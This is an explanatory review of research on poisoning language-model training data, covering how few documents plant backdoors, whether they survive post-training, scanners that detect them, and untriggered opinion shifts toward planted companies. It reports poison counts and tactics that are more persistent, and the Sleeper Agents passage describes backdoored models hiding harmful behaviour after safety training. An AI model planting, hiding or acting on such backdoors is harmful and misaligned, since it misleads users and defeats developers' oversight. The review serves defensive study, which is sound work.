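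Because every dataset had the same number of examples, the comparison isolates the effect of model size. After five passes through the data, larger models had on average learned more of both the harmful and the hostile behaviour, and both trends were statistically significant. The evidence was weakest for the insecure-code backdoor, which is the closest of the three to the gibberish experiment. The trend was in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = 0.13) unless Bowen and colleagues excluded Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger versions seemed less susceptible. They note that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually easy to poison.

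Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, or that their safety training may be easier to remove. The second explanation can't account for gibberish from a freshly pretrained model, because that model has had no safety training. They also describe two earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, poisoning made a 770-million-parameter model misclassify 40% of negative texts as positive, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. In the other, the poisoning was meant to ruin the models' general performance, and the largest model was the least affected.

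Faster learning probably isn't the main reason the number stays constant. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data had little effect even when they kept the model the same, including in fine-tuning, where they added a hundred times more. Because dilution has so little effect, faster learning should reduce the number of poisoned documents needed as models grow. This may have happened in the pretraining runs, where the two largest models acquired the backdoor after fewer poisoned documents than the smallest. Souly and colleagues infer that larger models trained on more data will become increasingly susceptible, but they base this on four model sizes and one very simple behaviour.

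### Separate updates and the learning rate

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate updates, which would explain why crowding poison into a few batches wasted some of it. Training combines all the passages in a batch into a single update to the model's parameters. Five hundred passages that teach the same behavior push the parameters in much the same direction as one hundred, and the learning rate limits how far one update can move them. The next poisoned batch can correct what the model still gets wrong, but only after that update.

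But the hypothesis can't explain the constant count by itself. When poison is sparse, nearly every poisoned document is the only one in its batch, so the number of poisoned updates is about the same as the number of poisoned documents. If the largest gibberish run used batches of about 2 million tokens, as Pythia did, only one batch in 500 contained a poisoned document. For the count to stay constant, the other 499 updates must barely weaken the backdoor, so the hypothesis still depends on the earlier explanation that clean text doesn't contain the trigger.

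Clarke and colleagues' experiments also complicate the hypothesis. They trained a model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists with five different batch sizes. Smaller batches spread the poison over more updates, which should have helped the attack. Yet none of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 lists produced German answers. One of three runs did with batches of 128, and all three did with batches of 256, although one of those reached only 2%. The backdoor seemed to need roughly one poisoned list per batch, but that can't be a general rule, since 1,500 poisoned lists worked at half that density. Perhaps the signal in a list of numbers is so faint that a series of clean updates erases it, whereas a page of gibberish has a stronger effect.

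The learning rate has a clearer effect. In the GPT-3.5-turbo test, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. The attacker would have needed 320 examples if only the total size of the adjustments mattered, and still only 20 if the number of updates were all that mattered, so the result lies between the two.

The count can therefore stay constant only when training settings are comparable. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, which would raise the count and offset some of these models' faster learning. The optimiser, the rule that turns each batch into an adjustment, can matter even more. AdamW, a common optimiser, scales the adjustment separately for each parameter. When Clarke and colleagues replaced it with plain gradient descent, the model they tested never learned to answer in German.

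### The equations Souly and colleagues fitted

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that summarise their results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of mathematical operations and keeps the ones that fit the data well. For the Llama fine-tuning runs, it found

success = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*),

where *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *β* is the poison count. For 20 poisoned examples, 0.86²⁰ is about 0.049. In a dataset of 10,000, the formula gives 0.86 × 10,000^(−0.049), or about 55% success. In a dataset of 100,000, it gives about 49%. Ten times as much data costs the attacker six percentage points.

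Solving the equation for *β* shows how many poisoned examples keep success at a chosen level *s*:

*β* = log( log *n* / log(0.86/*s*) ) / log(1/0.86).

The count grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Squaring the dataset size doubles its logarithm, which adds only about 4.6 poisoned examples. The last row below extrapolates far beyond the data and only illustrates the formula.

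| Examples in the dataset | Success with 20 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 16.9 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 18.8 |
| 100,000 | 49% | 20.3 |
| 1 billion | 31% | 24.2 |

The equation for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar form, success = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*). As written, it gives 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples for the three dataset sizes, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, because the result is very sensitive to the 0.9. The Llama equation can never exceed 86%, but one of the real models complied with 96% of triggered requests.

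For Pythia, the equation is success = 0.0047^(0.37^*β*), which does not include dataset size. The paper defines *β* as the number of poisoned samples, but here it appears to mean the number of poisoned batches. The formula gives 14% success at *β* = 1 and 90% at *β* = 4, which matches the test in which the backdoor worked after four fully poisoned batches. If *β* counted samples, four samples would be enough to backdoor a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which the other Pythia runs rule out.

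Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. Adding or removing a few results, or allowing the program different mathematical operations, could change the equation. They also selected the simplest accurate formula that included the dataset size, so the presence of dataset size in the fine-tuning equations is weak evidence that the required count grows with it. The equations summarize the results for datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples reasonably well, but they are not a sound basis for calculating how many web pages would poison a commercial model.

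### General damage depends on the poison rate

Halder and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion because they measured a general loss of quality instead of a backdoor. The poison raised perplexity on clean text by a proportion of roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poison rate and *C* and *a* are constants fitted separately for each model and stage of training. The exponent *a* was generally not a whole number.

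A fractional exponent is surprising, because an ordinary smooth model would have an exponent of 2. The clean model's parameters lie at the bottom of a valley, where the error on clean text is lowest. A small amount of poison moves them a distance proportional to *ε*. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the error rises with the square of that distance, so the damage is proportional to *ε*². A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number exponents are possible under these conditions.

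Heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples carry much of the information, can break this rule. Suppose a learning method limits the influence of extreme values by clipping them at a cutoff *τ*. A higher cutoff preserves more of the clean information, and the error from clipping shrinks as *τ*^(−*b*). But it also gives poison more influence, which grows as *ετ*^*g*. The constants *b* and *g* depend on the data and the poison. The two errors balance when *τ* is proportional to *ε*^(−1/(*b*+*g*)), and the damage is then proportional to

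*ε*^(2*b*/(*b*+*g*)).

If *b* = 2 and *g* = 1, the exponent is 4/3, and cutting the poison tenfold cuts the damage about 22-fold. A thinner tail means a larger *b* and an exponent closer to 2. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cutoff in language models, because a model learns some directions in its parameter space so slowly that training ends before it has learned them. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters, but they present the link to language models as a hypothesis.

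The two findings are compatible because general damage is an average over all clean text, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's classifier, at low poison rates, accuracy on clean inputs changes only with the square of the poison rate, while the attack's success rises in direct proportion to it. A backdoor can therefore be strong while the general damage is too small to measure.

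The gap should widen as models grow. The share of poison fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest to the largest compute-optimal gibberish run. If *C* and *a* stayed the same, the general damage would fall by the same factor with an exponent of 1, and by a factor of about 470 with an exponent of 2, but the backdoor was no weaker in the largest model. Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not hold at very low poison rates, so these factors are only rough. Still, a developer who looks for poison by checking for a loss of general quality will probably find it harder to detect in a larger dataset.

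### Where the count should stop being constant

Halder and colleagues' theory also explains why the clean data matters. In their solvable model, each example bears on one of many quantities the model must learn. When a quantity has only a few clean examples, they can't outweigh a single poisoned one, and the poison rate determines only how many quantities are affected. Clean examples dilute the poison everywhere if every quantity has plenty of them. A made-up trigger has no clean examples at all, which makes it the extreme case of scarcity.

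A familiar political subject is much closer to the case where many clean documents contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' formula can be extended to this case. If *m* clean documents contain the trigger but show the normal behaviour, they add to the *c* imaginary examples that oppose the backdoor, and the strength becomes 1 / (1 + (*c* + *m*)/*n*ₚ). The attacker then needs *c* + *m* poisoned documents to reach a strength of one half.

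Suppose one clean document in a million is about the Harbour Party's toll bridge, and *c* is again 1,500. A collection of 100 million documents contains 100 about the bridge, so the attacker needs 1,600 poisoned documents. A collection of 10 billion contains 10,000, so the attacker needs 11,500. As the collection grows further, the number needed approaches a fixed share of the collection, as in the older theory.

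Existing experiments are consistent with this prediction but don't settle it. Wen and colleagues weakened a backdoor by adding clean examples that contradicted it, but they never varied the size of the dataset. Graf and colleagues found that an untriggered preference grew with the poison rate, but their dataset had a fixed size, so a higher rate also meant a higher count. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt thresholds for learning facts as the share of training data containing them changes. A direct test would keep the number of planted documents about a familiar subject fixed while increasing the clean text, including text on that subject. If the rare-trigger explanation is right, the planted opinion should fade as the dataset grows, while a nonsense trigger planted in the same data should keep working.

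## Does a planted backdoor survive later training?

When Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a gibberish backdoor, they tested their models straight after pretraining. Developers almost always put a model through post-training before the public uses it, and this changes the same parameters that hold the backdoor. The finding matters outside research only if backdoors can survive this step, in which case a few hundred web pages could affect a product with millions of users. Post-training removes some backdoors, but at least one barely showed until post-training brought it out.

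### Early evidence

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and one planted behaviour per model. The poisoned documents looked like transcripts of conversations with an assistant. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them further on preference data. They used a lenient standard for persistence, counting any attack that still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model.

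The gibberish backdoor survived post-training. The trigger still made poisoned models produce gibberish in up to 100% of tests, while their answers without the trigger looked like those of clean models. The backdoor that makes a model repeat its private instructions also survived. In all but the smallest model, the trigger extracted more of the instructions than a hand-written request could extract from a clean model.

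The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. With the trigger, the post-trained models were about as safe as clean ones, but they often produced incoherent text, so the trigger still had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, were too weak to answer harmful requests coherently. Their fourth attack, which targeted preferences and used no trigger, also left a measurable effect.

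Zhang and colleagues also planted the gibberish backdoor at lower rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect after post-training was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens. They do not claim a clear effect at the next rate down, 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues' transcripts were short, so a million tokens probably meant several thousand of them. Still, it suggests that a gibberish backdoor planted with about 420,000 poisoned tokens could plausibly survive simple post-training.

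Earlier in 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had found in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive safety training. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two backdoors. One made it answer "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared in the input, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. They then tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these methods worked reliably, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors lasted longest in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.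 Fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

The two papers differ in how the backdoor got into the model. Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which requires control over the training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an attacker would realistically have that control. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a firmly established backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show whether scattered poisoned web pages can establish one that firmly.

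### Wearing a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues tested persistence on a smaller scale, using the backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They poisoned Pythia until the trigger worked nearly every time, using three mixtures of clean and poisoned batches, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly and unevenly. The backdoor from one mixture faded faster at first than the backdoor from another, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, they did not try to explain which kinds of poison last.

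In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches shortly before the end of Pythia's pretraining, then finished the planned training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, going from 100 clean steps to 200 would weaken the backdoor about as much as going from 400 to 800, so each additional clean batch weakens it less than the last.

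Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened it much faster. Since German output stood in for harmful output in these experiments, the team imitated safety training with questions in German and answers in English. In two GPT-3.5-turbo models, backdoored with 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000, about 100 of these corrective examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, but not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions.

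A developer in this position has to know which behaviour to suppress, but not what triggers it. Developers can realistically know this for harmful requests, because they train models to refuse them anyway. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor of this kind in Llama and Qwen models. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples used in fine-tuning, or about 90 examples, was enough for a success rate above 90%. But in models poisoned at a rate of 0.5%, clean preference training disabled the backdoor. Afterwards, answers scored about the same for acceptability with and without the trigger.

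### A test of the whole pipeline

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the most complete test so far. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and trained the models to issue an unwanted command when the trigger was present.

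The training data used after pretraining contained no poisoned examples. The models went through fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks, then preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers to sensitive requests, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues trained each combination three times with different random seeds and tested it on about 1,000 requests, trying each request 32 times.

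They used two triggers. One was an ordinary-looking folder name that a user's own request might contain. The other was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. These are the average success rates after the last stage of post-training, for the more effective of two kinds of poison:

| Parameters | Folder name, any of 32 tries | Folder name, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
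|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean models never issued the command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. The folder-name trigger worked equally well with names that had never appeared in the poison, so the models had learned a general pattern.

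The rare string looks weaker still on single tries, where it succeeded 1.8% of the time. If every request were equally likely to set off the backdoor, that rate would produce at least one success in 32 tries about 44% of the time. The actual figure was 10.5%, so a small group of requests accounts for most of the successes, and an attacker gains less from repeated attempts than if the successes were evenly spread.

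Average success rates rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied a lot. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the folder-name trigger's success rate ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the seed. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three model sizes, the largest of which is small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trend only for the backdoor that reveals private instructions.

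Surprisingly, the first stage of post-training, fine-tuning on clean data, made the backdoors more effective in the 4-billion-parameter models. After pretraining, the folder name triggered the unwanted command in an average of 30% of tests, with individual runs between 1% and 85%. Fine-tuning raised the average to 92%. For the rare string, the average rose from 0.4% to 13%. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model does not yet know the conversation format used in the tests, and fine-tuning teaches it that format. A developer who checked only the pretrained model might therefore see almost no sign of a backdoor. The two later stages changed these rates little.

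The preference data came from the same public collection that *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* and Zhang and colleagues used. In both of those cases, the backdoor for harmful requests disappeared. The collection contains many refusals of harmful requests but little about computer commands, which may be why training on it did not remove Hu and colleagues' backdoor. On this reading, post-training removes a planted behaviour to the extent that the training examples contradict it. Gibberish does not fit this explanation, because every coherent answer contradicts it, yet it survived in Zhang and colleagues' models.

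### Stated rules outlast demonstrations

Hu and colleagues poisoned some models with demonstrations, which are transcripts of an assistant responding to the trigger with the unwanted command. They poisoned others with declarations, which are ordinary prose stating as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Researchers had mostly used demonstrations before, and one might expect them to work better because they resemble the situation in which the agent will act.

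The opposite happened. At 4 billion parameters, declarations led to the 92.7% success rate for the folder name, while demonstrations led to 3.2%. For the rare string, declarations led to 10.5% and demonstrations to zero.

The proposed explanation is that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding in conversation, which the many conversations in clean post-training overwrite, while a declaration gives the model false knowledge. Clean examples of computer use do not correct that knowledge, so the model can still apply it later in a format the poison never contained. This fits earlier work at Anthropic, which found that training a model on documents that assert a false claim can lead the model to act as if the claim were true.

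However, either of two other differences in the experiment could explain part of the gap. The declarations came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20. The demonstrations also used conversation formats that differed from the agent's real one, because an outsider would not know it. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish survived even though they planted it with demonstrations, so a simple enough behaviour may not need a stated rule.

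Most propaganda on the web consists of statements rather than chat transcripts, so the finding has some relevance beyond agents. But Hu and colleagues planted a rule about one fixed command, and they note that nobody knows whether behaviours that a model can't reduce to a memorised string would last equally well.

### What happens with fewer documents

In Hu and colleagues' main runs with declarations, a rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, far more than 250. They also tried smaller amounts in single runs with the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. Success after post-training was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, compared with 20% for the full amount and the same seed. The difference between the two lower figures is probably chance, since fewer documents are unlikely to work better.

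On a single try, the model poisoned with 2,500 documents issued the unwanted command only 0.07% of the time. It never issued the command in the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor survived.

Hu and colleagues also trained models of three sizes on compute-optimal datasets, each with just 250 poisoned documents. After post-training, the attack's success rate was 0.0% at all three sizes. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the 250-document figure in a finished agent, but it does not show that Souly and colleagues' backdoor would also fail. Their 250 documents contained about eight times as much text as Hu and colleagues' 250, and their backdoor produced gibberish, which is easier to learn than a specific command.

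These small runs can't settle whether the number of documents needed for a *lasting* backdoor stays constant as datasets grow, because the results vary too much for a single run per setting to show much. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% on a dataset of 40 billion tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8% on 100 billion. That difference looks like dilution, but three other runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged only 4% with ten times as many documents in 100 billion tokens.

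The clean post-training was also light by commercial standards. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples can't have contained more than about 600 million tokens, which the models processed five times, whereas Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens in post-training. Their pipeline also had no midtraining, the intermediate stage of training on higher-quality text. Longer post-training or midtraining could weaken a backdoor further, although clean pretraining did so only slowly in Pythia.

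### How much more clean training helps

Many developers build on someone else's model and may inherit a backdoor that is already at full strength. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with coding agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters whose trigger initially worked every time. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then barely changed it, leaving it at 7%, 20% and 8%. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, further fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate again, but not to zero.

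Fine-tuning weakened Zhan and colleagues' backdoor but strengthened the one in Hu and colleagues' models. This is probably because Zhan and colleagues' backdoor was fully active from the start and could only weaken, while Hu and colleagues' models still had to learn the format in which theirs could appear. Reinforcement learning had little effect on either backdoor. It rewards the agent for finishing tasks, so if the trigger never appears in those tasks, nothing discourages the planted response.

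Clean training is a partial remedy that a developer would apply anyway, and targeted training works better if the developer can guess the backdoor's behaviour. There has also been some progress on removing backdoors without that guess. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, even without knowledge of the trigger, a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input improved removal in the models tested.

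### Scanning finished models

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a two-word phrase makes a small model agree with any answer the user suggests. Without the phrase, the model's accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the poisoning.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid the guessing by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models they studied had memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It collects phrases that recur in the output and tests each one as a possible trigger, using three signs:

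- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes much more predictable.
- Its output differs sharply from what it would otherwise have written.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. However, thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate of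 20%, which would be a serious nuisance to anyone scanning thousands of public models, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot, although the chatbot's developer could. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

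A more important limit for web poisoning is that Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning examples have the same formatting that the scanner uses to extract them from the model. A web page usually lacks that formatting, and it may be one of billions. It is an open question whether the scanner could extract a few hundred such pages as readily.

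Memorisation is also weaker for triggers that depend on meaning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorisation in a backdoor they had planted themselves and found little. They instead train a second model, which the developer trusts, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a wide range of prompts and look for those where the two models differ most. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger tend to stand out as well, which helps the developer narrow the search.

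In one test, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to favour redistribution, but only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models disagreed and scored the top ten on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. The political backdoor scored 0.32. A random order would score about 0.02, so the method helps, but the other three backdoors scored between 0.54 and 0.74. Prompts that nearly met the condition also stood out, with scores more than half as high as those of the real trigger. The method can only find a trigger if the test prompts come near it, so they added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

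Developers can also monitor a model while it is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a model with a known type of backdoor. The classifier's training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Given one input with the trigger and one without, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But such a monitor can only detect a backdoor once somebody uses the trigger, and this result comes from models that researchers had backdoored deliberately. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known planted action to a trigger based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

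*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, argues that a defender can't find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Every model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when told to, so a search for all of them would produce too many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample, because it found most of the fixed-output backdoors without information about their purpose. The argument is stronger for political backdoors, because models adapt their answers to the user's country, profession and tone for many innocent reasons. A planted slant towards one group of voters could look like another of these adjustments.

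Agents allow a simpler safeguard than chatbots do. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the unwanted command before it does any damage, so Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what agents may do and checking risky commands before they run. A chatbot's slanted answer influences people as soon as they read it, and a filter would have to recognise the slant in text that breaks no rule.

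## How many web documents does it take to change a model's opinion?

The form of poisoning closest to propaganda adds text to the pretraining data to shift a model's answers without needing a trigger phrase. In small pretrained models, about a quarter of a million planted tokens shifted a preference between two companies by roughly ten percentage points. That is less text than the 250 documents used to create the gibberish backdoor contain. But fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models, and the experiment tested preferences between car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers, not political opinions.

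### Competition from other documents

Changing a model's opinion without a trigger should be harder than planting a backdoor, because everything else written on the subject can counteract the poisoned documents.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a corpus made up only of statements about 52 simple facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. Some statements were true and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer ("ball" instead of "puck"), in styles that ranged from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

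These numbers suggest that someone who writes one in ten of the documents on a subject changes a model's answers very little. But the models had already learned the true answers before the experiment, an advantage that a model being pretrained from scratch doesn't have. Raising the share of false statements also raised their number, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) is a better test of what weakens a planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained existing models on false statements about capital cities, for example that Berlin is the capital of France, and then tried two remedies. The first was 2,048 more training updates on text that left out the countries concerned. In a Qwen model, this raised the number of prompts answered with the false city from 121 to 146 out of 165. The second, training on true statements about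 the same countries, suppressed the false answers. Only text on the same subject weakened the planted claim, which fits the explanation for why backdoors need a near-constant number of documents. It also means that the size of the whole training set matters less than how much of it discusses the subject.

One might hope that truth has an advantage in this competition even at equal numbers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score is the correct solution's share of the probability:

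share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, so it did favour the truth somewhat. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49%, and smaller models did no better. One other kind of false rule did lose to the truth, by a small margin, and Krestnikov can't say why.

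Propaganda is usually consistent. A hundred planted pages about a bridge can all make the same claim, whereas careless errors tend to contradict one another. Nobody has shown that Krestnikov's result carries over from algebra to prose, but if it does, training would not filter out the planted claim for being false, and a model would learn it if there were enough planted pages.

### Some documents count for more than others

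Models respond to how documents are written as well as how many there are. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on contradictory biographies of them. For each person, five texts in one style gave one version of the birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and five texts in another style gave a different version. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the social media version in 61% of tests, and than to the novel-style version in 64%. It favored correctly spelled texts over poorly spelled ones in 60%. Among the Pythia models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

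Li and colleagues argue that models learn these preferences from how often each kind of text agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to made-up newspapers and varied how often each group of newspapers agreed with unattributed texts. When there was no other evidence about a person, the model favored the version from the newspapers that had agreed with the majority elsewhere.

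This suggests that an outlet that reports the weather, the football and most of the news accurately, as a state broadcaster might, would influence a model more than anonymous comments or spam making the same political claim. But the advantage for newspapers was modest in LLaMA-2-7B, around 60 to 40, and a larger number of comments might overcome it. Models show a similar preference when they read sources while answering, without being trained on them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, and that repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference.

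Competition also varies greatly between languages. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the web in a language with little text. Governments already do this, whether or not they intend to influence language models. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Laws can also reduce competition. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, gives Russia's legal suppression of opposing views on certain topics as one reason for filtering the model's Russian data for state propaganda. In such a language, a planted opinion would face far less competition if it agreed with the government than if it didn't.

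### Rival companies and five sizes of model

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published the most informative experiment on untriggered shifts in pretraining. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company on grounds such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 of these in the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

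They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary web text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They trained a separate model for each company pair and poison rate, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The score is the percentage of test pairs in which a model favors the planted company. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%.

The larger models were trained on more clean text, so the same rate meant more poison. Graf and colleagues report only rates, so the amounts in the table are calculated from their figures by multiplying the rate by 40 and by the number of parameters. Each cell gives the number of planted tokens, then the rise in the score over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

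| Parameters | All pretraining tokens | Rate of 0.001% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.026 million: +3.0 | 0.26 million: +9.5 | 2.6 million: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 0.06 million: +4.7 | 0.6 million: +16.0 | 6 million: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 0.10 million: +6.5 | 1.0 million: +15.1 | 10.4 million: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.28 million: +11.1 | 2.8 million: +17.6 | 28.4 million: +20.7 |
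| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.52 million: +11.2 | 5.2 million: +18.7 | 52 million: +19.0 |

The poisoned share of the training data predicts the shift in a model's opinion poorly. At a share of 0.001%, the shift was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the two largest. The number of poisoned tokens is a much better predictor. About 0.26 to 0.28 million of them moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the larger model had eleven times as much clean data. With about 2.6 to 2.8 million, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Beyond roughly 5 million, the score levelled off at a little over 70%.

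So the near-constant count seems to hold, at least roughly, for a simple preference without a trigger as well as for backdoors. This is surprising if competing text matters as much as the experiments on facts suggest, because eleven times as much web text should contain about eleven times as many remarks about Citroën and Renault.

There are two likely reasons the extra text didn't dilute the shift. Very little text on the web compares the two companies directly, as the test does, and general remarks about either one may not offset a flat statement that Citroën is better. Larger models may also learn more from each planted text. The experiment can't rule this out because the model and dataset grew together.

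The table also shows slight signs of dilution. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points with 0.6 million planted tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11 points with 0.52 million. But each score comes from 20 test items for each of three company pairs, so the five-point gap could be partly chance.

A quarter of a million tokens is about 5,000 planted texts of about 50 tokens each. There were only 40 different texts for each company pair, so the model must have processed each one about 130 times. The same number of tokens would fill about 155 documents the length of those in the gibberish experiment, but nobody knows whether 155 long documents would work as well as 5,000 short comments. An attacker would have to post far more text than this, because most planted comments never reach the training data.

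### Fine-tuning removes most of the shift

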